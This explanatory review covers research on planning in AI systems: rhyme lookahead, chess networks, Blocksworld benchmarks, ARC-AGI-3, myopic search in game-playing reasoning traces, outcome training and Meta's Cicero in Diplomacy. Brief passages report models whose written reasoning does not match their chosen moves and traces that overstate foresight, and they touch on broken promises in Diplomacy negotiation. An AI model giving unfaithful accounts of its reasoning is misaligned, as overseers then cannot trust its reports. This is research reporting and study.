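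Researchers developed simpler measures of planning and applied them to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The set included both base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3-32B. The researchers divided planning into forward planning, in which the model represents a property of a later word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

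Researchers tested forward planning by computing the average activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracting the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Karvonen used the same method to find a direction for chess skill. If the model plans ahead, adding the difference at a single token should change a rhyme it writes many tokens later. After a first line about a house built of "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B was more likely to continue "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick" than with "sun and rain". With the difference added, "sun and rain" became the more likely ending.

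To test backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't show what the line has to rhyme with. If the model still often writes "trick", the earlier words must have been leading towards that rhyme. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

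The base models therefore showed some planning, although it was generally weaker than in the instruction-tuned versions. The intervention worked much less reliably in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming. The planning in base models is the best evidence from the rhyming studies that next-token prediction can produce lookahead in ordinary language, but the training text of recent base models may include AI-generated text.

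### How far ahead the planning reaches

The evidence that models plan looks weaker under a stricter test. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that finding information about a future word inside a model doesn't establish that the model is planning. A program that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has no need to plan, even though an observer could probably predict its later outputs from its internal state. They require evidence that the internal representation both causes the later word and affects the words leading up to it.

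Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" before choosing the article. Of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models they tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose the more common "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off the activation patterns that represent the planned word made correct choices of "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors in the models that had failed.

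This lookahead covers only a word or two. On couplets, the larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom chose words far in advance to prepare for it. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Maar and colleagues, who call planning universal in the models they tested, including Qwen3. How far ahead the planning affects word choice may explain part of the difference. In Gemma2 9B, they found two components that carried information about the rhyme to later words, usually with a significant effect only towards the end of the line. A rhyme chosen early that affects only the last few words would count as backward planning on one measure and as little long-range planning on the other.

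In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. They looked for features that represented a later word and would change the words before it if suppressed, but found none. The features for "habit" became important only when the model was about to write that word. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme for the same line, but Gemma seems to have improvised, so a successful rhyme alone is not evidence of lookahead.

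The same researchers then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions on short programming tasks. From 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, they identified 13 in which it planned and 11 in which it improvised. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The instruction-tuned model has a perfect score because the researchers chose only tasks it could solve, so the size of the gap between the two models means little. The difference between the base model's two scores is more informative, but it comes from only 24 tasks.

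In many of the planning tasks, the base model also had features that met the criteria for planning. One task was to calculate a tetrahedral number, for which the formula is

$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

Both versions of Gemma had features for the "2" in the last bracket before they wrote the formula. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which belonged to a different, incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. This fits their examples, but it is a conclusion about one small model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that where planning information forms inside a model depends on the model's size and design, which is another reason not to generalise from one family.

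### Planning for form and planning for an outcome

A rhyme is a property of the text, and the model writes every word of the line itself, so no one else's response can disrupt the plan. Planning the rhyme also helps with prediction, because most couplets in the training data rhyme, and a model that anticipates the last word can better predict the words before it. The model can do all of this without representing what will happen after someone reads the poem.

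The programming tasks come closer to planning for an outcome, because a program either works or doesn't. But the features that Nainani and colleagues found represented tokens such as "2" and "sort", not whether the program would pass its tests. The base model prepared for the minus sign in a wrong formula the same way it prepared for the "2" in the right one. It looked ahead to text it was likely to write, which helps in reaching a goal only if that text is correct.

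Planning for form is still relevant to strategy, because a player planning a move also has to represent a later state and let it influence an earlier choice. The rhyming models do this with their own later words, which doesn't show that a model can do it with someone else's. But if a model can also represent an opponent's probable reply, it might use the same kind of mechanism to choose its message.

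An experiment could distinguish planning for an outcome from planning only the form of a text by changing the consequences while keeping the form constant. For example, researchers could have a model write a letter asking a buyer for a certain price, and alter only the model's internal representation of the buyer's likely answer. A model that plans for the outcome should then ask for a different price in its opening sentence, while one that plans only the form might write an equally elegant letter with the same price.

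### Learned lookahead in chess networks

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Unlike the networks trained on game transcripts, this one receives a board position directly and gives a probability for each legal move. The program provides a useful contrast with training on text because it resembles AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games against itself. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but Cruz tested the network alone, in a single pass.

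He used puzzles with one winning first move and a known best continuation. To test whether the network used information about a later move, he altered the position slightly so that the original first move was no longer best. He then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. If the network's choice depends on the square where a piece would land two or four moves later, replacing that square's activations should make the correct first move less probable.

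Erik Jenner and colleagues had used this method in 2024 to find lookahead to the third move, which is the player's own second move because both sides' moves are counted. They also identified a component that carried information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. Cruz extended the result to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. Linear probes predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, but more accurately than probes of a network with random parameters.

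The network also evaluated more than one continuation. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, changing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. This is closer to strategic planning than the rhyming results are, because the network compares lines of play that lead to different outcomes on the board.

The lookahead varied a lot with the position. For the fifth move, the effect was strong in puzzles where the first two moves landed on one square and the next two on another, but barely detectable where the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that the network could solve but weaker networks found difficult, so the results show what the network can do in favourable cases. Seven chess moves aren't comparable with seven steps on a star graph, because a chess position offers many choices at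 each step.

The evidence about the opponent's moves is weaker. Probes found some information about the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, but replacing the activations for the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may use this information less directly, in a way the method misses. This is the most important gap for strategy because a good plan depends on anticipating the opponent's reply.

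Leela's network shows that lookahead can be learned without language, but not that learning it requires training on game outcomes. Running the same tests on a network trained only on game records, such as Karvonen's, would provide a better comparison. If replacing information about a later move changed that network's first move, that would be evidence that predicting players' moves had taught it to look ahead as well as to track the board.

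## Planning tests and the effect of training on outcomes

Most of the lookahead experiments gave a model only one forward pass. A model that writes a chain of thought can keep intermediate results and may plan much further ahead. Researchers measure this by giving the model a problem and checking its whole plan. Early language models failed these tests almost completely. The best recent ones do about as well as programs built for planning, but they were all trained on outcomes too. Comparing smaller models before and after this training gives some idea of what it added.

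### How a machine checks a plan

The standard planning problem is Blocksworld, the block-stacking task that Núñez-Molina and colleagues also used. A robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time, and can't move a block that has something on top of it. Suppose that block C is on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
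2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Putting B on C first lengthens the plan to ten actions. This move achieves half of the goal in two actions, but it leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three, so the robot has to take the tower apart and start again.

A checking program starts with a list of facts, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". For each action, it checks that the list contains everything that must be true beforehand. If anything is missing, it rejects the plan; otherwise, it updates the list. After the last action, it compares the list with the goal. Good writing can't make up for a missing step, so the test measures planning separately from rhetorical skill. Most tests accept any valid plan, including the one with ten actions. But blocks don't respond to the robot as an opponent would, so these tests cover only one part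 of strategy, working out consequences.

### Blocks with other names

Many texts describe stacking objects, and a model could write a plausible plan from memory without tracking the facts. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, addresses this by renaming the actions and facts while leaving the rules unchanged. The new names are misleading words in one version, where "attack" might mean picking up a block, and random strings in another. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach the goal, because it treats every name as an arbitrary label.

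Early models could hardly solve the renamed problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names and one of 600 with random names. BLOOM, another large model, solved none of 50. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 with misleading names and 12 of 600 with random names. *PlanBench* concluded that whatever success GPT-4 had with ordinary names came more likely from pattern matching than from reasoning. GPT-4 also wasn't reliably better at problems with short plans, though a solver that worked step by step should have been.

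GPT-3 and BLOOM were base models, so their failures are among the few planning results that bear directly on prediction alone. But they are weak evidence about what prediction can teach, because both models are old and neither had learned to write long chains of thought. The prompts were also instructions, which suit base models poorly. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that even post-trained models given the original PlanBench prompt often mistook the starting arrangement of the blocks, so its method has the model summarise the arrangement before it plans.

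Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind these tests, and his colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan, though they can help other programs plan. As Chen, Li and colleagues summarise this view in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a model that writes one token after another can't carry out the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. Results at the time supported this. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems with ordinary names, but such models still did poorly on the renamed ones.

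Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, weakened the claim within months. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems, which involve three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. It solved 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when they were random. The model evidently still relied on the familiar names, but it couldn't have solved over 200 problems full of meaningless strings by remembering stories about blocks. The argument from token-by-token writing is also weaker for a model with a long chain of thought, which can write that an idea fails and then try another.

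The renaming test is more informative when a model passes than when it fails. A person would probably also do worse with blocks called "xq7" and actions called "vrolt", because strange names are harder to keep track of. So a lower score doesn't show that a model was only recalling plans.

### Frontier models and classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight kinds of task from a 2023 international planning competition, including block stacking, parcel transport and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and generated 45 new problems of each kind. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks, and some problems had plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the formal rules and two examples from other kinds of task, and couldn't use tools. The classical planners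 had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. A program called VAL checked the language models' plans.

| Solver | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
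| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date, at least for models that have had outcome training and can write out their reasoning. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Corrêa and colleagues attribute its improvement over GPT-4.1 to training on problems that require reasoning. That is likely, but the models also differ in other ways.

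Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other kinds of task from their structure alone, so in those cases it may have drawn on similar problems in its training. It never recognised the remaining four kinds. The number solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 in the recognised kinds and from 141 in the others. If recognition were the main reason for its success, the drop should have been larger in the kinds it didn't recognise.

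The totals don't show how much results varied between tasks. In a task about making sandwiches for children, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from there, a well-known method that works for any number of blocks. Following it without error for hundreds of steps is a considerable achievement, but it doesn't require comparing possible futures. The method also works only because blocks stay where the robot puts them, and an opponent who noticed it could exploit it.

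Classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan, which this comparison didn't require. They also often need only seconds on one processor for tasks that require a cluster of processors to run a language model. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), an earlier comparison of nine language models with the planner Fast Downward, concluded that language models needed to work with such planners to be consistent.

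### Games that come without instructions

The solvers in these tests know the rules and the goal from the start. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players neither. A player has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, when the foundation released the test in March 2026, people with no instructions solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

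That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 20 actions where the person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. This person is the second best of ten first-time players. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved levels by trying many actions, or that it solved hardly any.

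Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two figures for GPT-6 Astra in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra also finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person. It inferred rules, wrote them down in its own shorthand, and used them to plan.

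The two figures for Astra come from different harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, whereas the other preserves its reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. Under the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% with medium reasoning effort to 62.7% with maximum effort. Under the other, it scored 98.4% even at medium effort, so preserving its reasoning helped more in this game than increasing the effort spent on each move.

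An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8% under a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action and 38.3% under OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considered such settings fair if they weren't designed for the test and every customer could use them.

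A person who writes a harness for a particular game has done part of the planning. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Using new games doesn't rule out that a model was trained on similar ones either. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. According to The Decoder, results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect this. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results can't show what Anthropic trained on, and they came before Astra's.

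Discovering a goal by acting is close to what a strategist does with an unfamiliar opponent. It also bears on Ortega and colleagues' concern about predictors that mistake their own actions for an expert's. The models that succeed have learned to treat their actions as experiments. The scores cannot show whether they learned this from text, rewards or both.

### Search trees in written reasoning

A correct plan doesn't show how a model found it, so Chen and colleagues studied the reasoning that models write while they play a game against each other. They chose four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. The game is much rarer in text than chess, which makes it harder for a model to play from memory.

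In the tournament, 27 models played each other, four games per pair, for 1,404 games. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces in 1,092 games. The excluded models include several of the strongest in the tournament, and all 27 date from 2025 or earlier.

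To make the traces comparable, the researchers had GPT-5 convert each one into a search tree. A tree records the moves that a model explicitly considered and what it expected to follow. Cells have a row and a column number, both counted from zero. A trace that considers two first moves, and two replies to one of them, gives this tree:

- The model plays (2,4).
  - The opponent replies (1,3).
  - The opponent replies (2,2).
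- The model plays (0,3).

Its breadth is two, because the model considered two first moves. Its depth is also two, counted in plies, which are single moves by either player. The researchers checked GPT-5's conversions against 140 traces converted by hand. GPT-5 found the same depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%, and most of the remaining trees differed only slightly.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The most convincing comparison is between two levels of reasoning effort in one model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B. With high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often, although its parameters were the same. The benefit came from the trees' breadth. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead didn't win significantly more.

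The models' depth averaged 1.78 plies and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48, so in a typical trace the model considers its own move and sometimes a reply. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated their depth at 4 to 6 plies, increasing with skill. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted moves that models had written down, whereas the earlier researchers inferred depth by fitting a mathematical model to people's moves. The experiments on rhymes and chess networks also suggest that a language model may look ahead within a forward pass, which its trace would not show.

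### Whether the deeper branches affect the move

Writing down a branch is not the same as using it. To find out which parts of the trees influenced the moves, Chen and colleagues compared four mathematical models of how a language model might choose. Each begins with a formula $h(s)$ that scores a position $s$ by counting features such as two or three pieces in a row, with the opponent's features counting against the player. The four models use the tree differently:

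- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.
- The myopic model scores only the position right after each first move in the tree and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount model mixes the two.
- The no-tree model ignores the tree and scores every legal move.

After a first move, the opponent is next to play. The discount model gives that position the value

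$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $s'$ stands for the positions that the opponent's replies lead to. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is the full-tree model, and if $\gamma$ is 0, it is the myopic one. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to $e^{V}$.

For example, suppose a trace considers moves X and Y. The position looks worth 5 right after X, but the best reply reduces it to −4. The position looks worth 3 right after Y, and the best reply reduces it to 2.

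| Model of the choice | Value of X | Value of Y | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −4 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Discount, with $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | 88% |

A player who chooses X does so despite having written down the reply that refutes it. Over many turns, such choices make the myopic model fit better.

The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models that had enough usable traces. One other language model had too few. When the two predictions differed and one was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every language model. But the study of human players had found that a model with search predicted their moves better.

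The result depends somewhat on the scoring formula. If the formula judged deep positions badly, the deeper branches would seem to have no influence, even for a player who used them well. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more general formula, and the myopic model again fitted better for all 13. But $\gamma$ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B with medium effort, so the deeper branches had some influence.

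In another test, the researchers deleted paragraphs from three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. In every condition, the researchers deleted the final decision so that the model couldn't copy it.

| Other text deleted | How often the move changed (three models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the largest branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
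| The chosen branch, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changes the choice, so the reasoning clearly matters. But restoring the paragraphs that discuss only the first move brings back nearly all of the original choices, and restoring the replies adds almost nothing. This test has a weakness, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move may be a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model reached by considering the replies. Restoring that paragraph would also restore the result of the deeper search. The deletions therefore support the myopic model less strongly than the percentages suggest, though the analysis of moves doesn't have this problem.

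A myopic player can still take the opponent into account. The formula counts the opponent's threats on the board, and the language models that gave these threats more weight won more often. A player can block a line of three just by noticing it, without searching ahead. The models don't seem to use a predicted reply to reject a move that looks good now.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network ignores deep branches. It may not be able to combine values from branches scattered across a long text. It may have learned simpler rules, such as responding to obvious threats. Or ignoring deep branches may be sensible, because they would mislead a model that often misjudges positions several moves ahead. If the last explanation is right, more accurate models should use deeper branches more. Researchers could test this on newer models if companies released complete traces.

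The deep branches read like a careful player's notes, so someone who judged the models by them would overrate the models' foresight. But the list of first moves and the immediate assessment of each do affect which move the models choose.

### One try and a hundred tries

Outcome training could improve a model by teaching it to solve problems that the base model can't, or by making it more reliable on problems that the base model solves occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these effects in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting each model attempt a problem many times.

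If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries, its chance of at least one success is 5% with one try, 40% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. A model that usually fails on a single try may therefore still find a correct solution when given many. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one success in $k$ tries pass@k.

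Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each with probability 0.05. Outcome training raises the probability of solving the first to 0.6 and reduces that of solving the second to zero, because the model now always approaches both problems in the way that works for the first.

| Tries per problem | Base model, expected share solved | Trained model, expected share solved |
|---|---|---|
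| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is six times as good on one try but falls behind when each model gets fourteen or more. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama base model with 8 billion, to versions whose only post-training was being rewarded for correct answers. The trained versions did better on one try, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one of these tests, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 tries.

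Many tries also give more chances to reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same trend appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a solution has to pass a set of tests. But the programming comparisons started from models that already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare pure base models with outcome-trained ones.

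Yue and colleagues conclude that current outcome training makes a model more likely to use some methods it already had, and sometimes less likely to use others, but doesn't create new ways of reasoning. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers and can acquire methods it lacked.

This is the best evidence so far that models learn a good deal of multi-step reasoning from prediction, though, as before, a recent base model may have been trained on text written by reasoning models. The base models succeeded even without examples in the prompt, though their answers were often messy as a result. But pass@k is a lenient test of ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough tries, even random tokens would produce a correct solution.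 They think they used few enough tries for the results to be meaningful, and the valid reasoning they found supports this, but there is no sharp line between an ability the model has and one it doesn't.

Reliability also matters more in strategy than in mathematics. Someone with a hundred attempted proofs can check them all and keep the one that works. A negotiator usually can't make a hundred opening offers to the same buyer, and a bad one may end the talks. Errors also add up over a game. A player who must make 20 good moves in a row succeeds 36% of the time if the probability of finding each one is 0.95, and 82% of the time if it is 0.99. Outcome training could therefore turn a model that occasionally produces a winning sequence of moves into a competent player, even if it only made good choices more frequent.

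### Getting past the base model's limit

Rewards might not extend what a model can do, because the usual training method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. An approach that the base model almost never uses will therefore rarely be rewarded, however good it is. The star graphs present a similar difficulty, since a model could not discover the first step from examples.

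*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a training method designed to address this problem. The method first uses repeated tries to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new ways of solving them reliable. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models trained this way improved both when given one try and when given 256, so they gained coverage as well as reliability.

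This answers the practical question of whether training that includes reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version. It is a weaker answer to the theoretical question, because the teacher supplied the new methods. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a model can learn new methods from a teacher. Neither result rules out that a model would learn new methods without a teacher if it were trained on rewards for much longer, or if it interacted with an environment over many turns during training. Yue and colleagues recommend trying both.

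### Training language models on chess with rewards

Chess would be a good place to test this because it has an opponent and a clear result, but most attempts to improve a language model's chess have relied on a teacher too. *ChessArena* (2025) describes training two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B. They learned first from conversations about chess rules and tactics, then from selected games between models, and finally from rewards based on Stockfish's analysis of their moves. A reward for each move is easier to learn from than a single result at the end of the game, but it means the model is learning from the judgement of a program that searches. Improvement under such a reward shows that a language model can learn good chess from that program, but doesn't show that it can discover good chess by winning and losing.

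The examples used to train a model also affect whether its written reasoning matches its moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate chess examples, then applied reinforcement learning. When the examples gave only the best move in each position, the model played the strongest chess after reinforcement learning, but its reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. When the examples showed sequences of several moves, the model played about as well, its reasoning matched its moves, and the reinforcement learning was more stable. With this training, the model outplayed the leading open reasoning models.

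Such a mismatch can persist because a reward for the result doesn't depend on whether the reasoning led to the move or merely preceded it. Chen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from four-in-a-row and propose rewarding models for using deep lookahead as well as for winning. The chess result suggests that training on suitable examples before using rewards might achieve some of the same effect with less effort.

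In self-play, a model learns without a teacher by playing both sides, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. Even a weak player wins about half of its decisive games against a copy of itself, so its attempts don't all fail. As the player improves, so does its opponent. Systems trained by reinforcement learning have found new strategies in games such as Go and surpassed people, so Yue and colleagues had expected training with rewards to help language models more than they found it did. But a language model is far less likely to come across a new method by chance, because it chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, most of them useless, while a Go program chooses among a few hundred legal moves.

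In a two-player game that one side must lose, a model can reasonably train against a copy of itself instead of other opponents, because a move that is sound against the best reply is safe against any other. This no longer holds when players can gain by cooperating, because the right move then depends on what the other player expects and whether they keep their promises. A model that has only played against itself may learn habits that people don't share.

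## Strategy and talk measured separately in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which players need allies, so practising against copies of oneself is poor preparation for it. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and each power starts with three or four. The number of centres a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can keep, and capturing 18 centres wins the game outright.

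Each turn, players negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. A single unit usually can't dislodge another, so most attacks need support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Much of the negotiation is about this support, but promises aren't binding. England may promise to support a German move into Sweden and then attack Germany instead, and Germany will find out only when the players reveal their orders.

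People also play a silent version, called gunboat or no-press Diplomacy, with the same map, units and orders. This helps separate strategy from rhetoric, because wording can't affect the result of a silent game, and an experimenter can add or remove messages without changing any other rule. Silent players still communicate a little, and they still have to work out what the others intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes moves that they make to signal their intentions rather than to gain ground.

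### A planner with a language model attached

Cicero, a program from Meta, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages.

Cicero's planner predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation so far, considering both how good an action is and how often people choose it. It then selects the best response. It learned to evaluate positions through self-play, a form of outcome training. An earlier program trained by self-play alone had become superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect. Cicero's training therefore penalised the planner for straying too far from human play.

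The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. It first learned to restore corrupted passages of internet text, a task related to next-token prediction, and then learned from human games on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of those games included messages, nearly 13 million in all. Before this second stage, the researchers used another model to label each message with the orders it implied for the sender and the recipient, which they call the message's intent.

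During a game, the planner supplies the intent and the language model puts it into words. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and plans to move into Bulgaria with Austrian support, the language model writes a request for that support. The planner revises the plan every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and new messages follow the revised plan. A set of filters discards messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would be strategically harmful.

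Two details of this design affect later measurements. Cicero bases its messages on the orders it intends to give that turn, which makes it mostly honest. When it decides what to ask of another player, it considers only actions that player is likely to take, then picks the one that benefits Cicero most.

To find out what the board and the plan contributed, experts rated messages written for 126 situations by three versions of the language model:

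| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and plan | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The version given only the conversation wrote messages that contradicted the board in nearly four cases out of ten. It had to guess where the units were, so these errors don't show that it had failed to learn the game. But it had learned to write Diplomacy messages without necessarily being able to tell whether they made sense.

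In 2022, Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. A league score depends on both planning and talk, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Cicero playing against copies of itself

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, set out to separate the two. They ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, they chose three powers at random to exchange messages while the other four stayed silent. The three talking players used one of three kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

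- ordinary messages, as Cicero normally writes them
- only the parts of messages that concerned game actions
- messages picked at random from old human games, matched by sender, recipient and year

A random message looks like Diplomacy talk but is unlikely to fit the situation. If only the form of a message helps a player, random messages should help as much as real ones.

The researchers then estimated how the kind of message and the choice of power affected the final number of supply centres. Messages about game actions, the most effective kind, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). An average player finishes with just under five centres, so the choice of power made a large difference, while message content made little or none.

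This is good evidence that messages contributed little to Cicero's results against itself, but it doesn't show that talk is unimportant in Diplomacy. Seven copies of one planner can predict each other's moves fairly well without messages. The comparison was also with random messages rather than silence, so it measures the value of relevant messages. A message can only help if the recipient responds to it, which Cicero seldom does.

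### Twenty wins in 24 games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues also arranged 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew they would be facing a program. Each game had about 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation before each.

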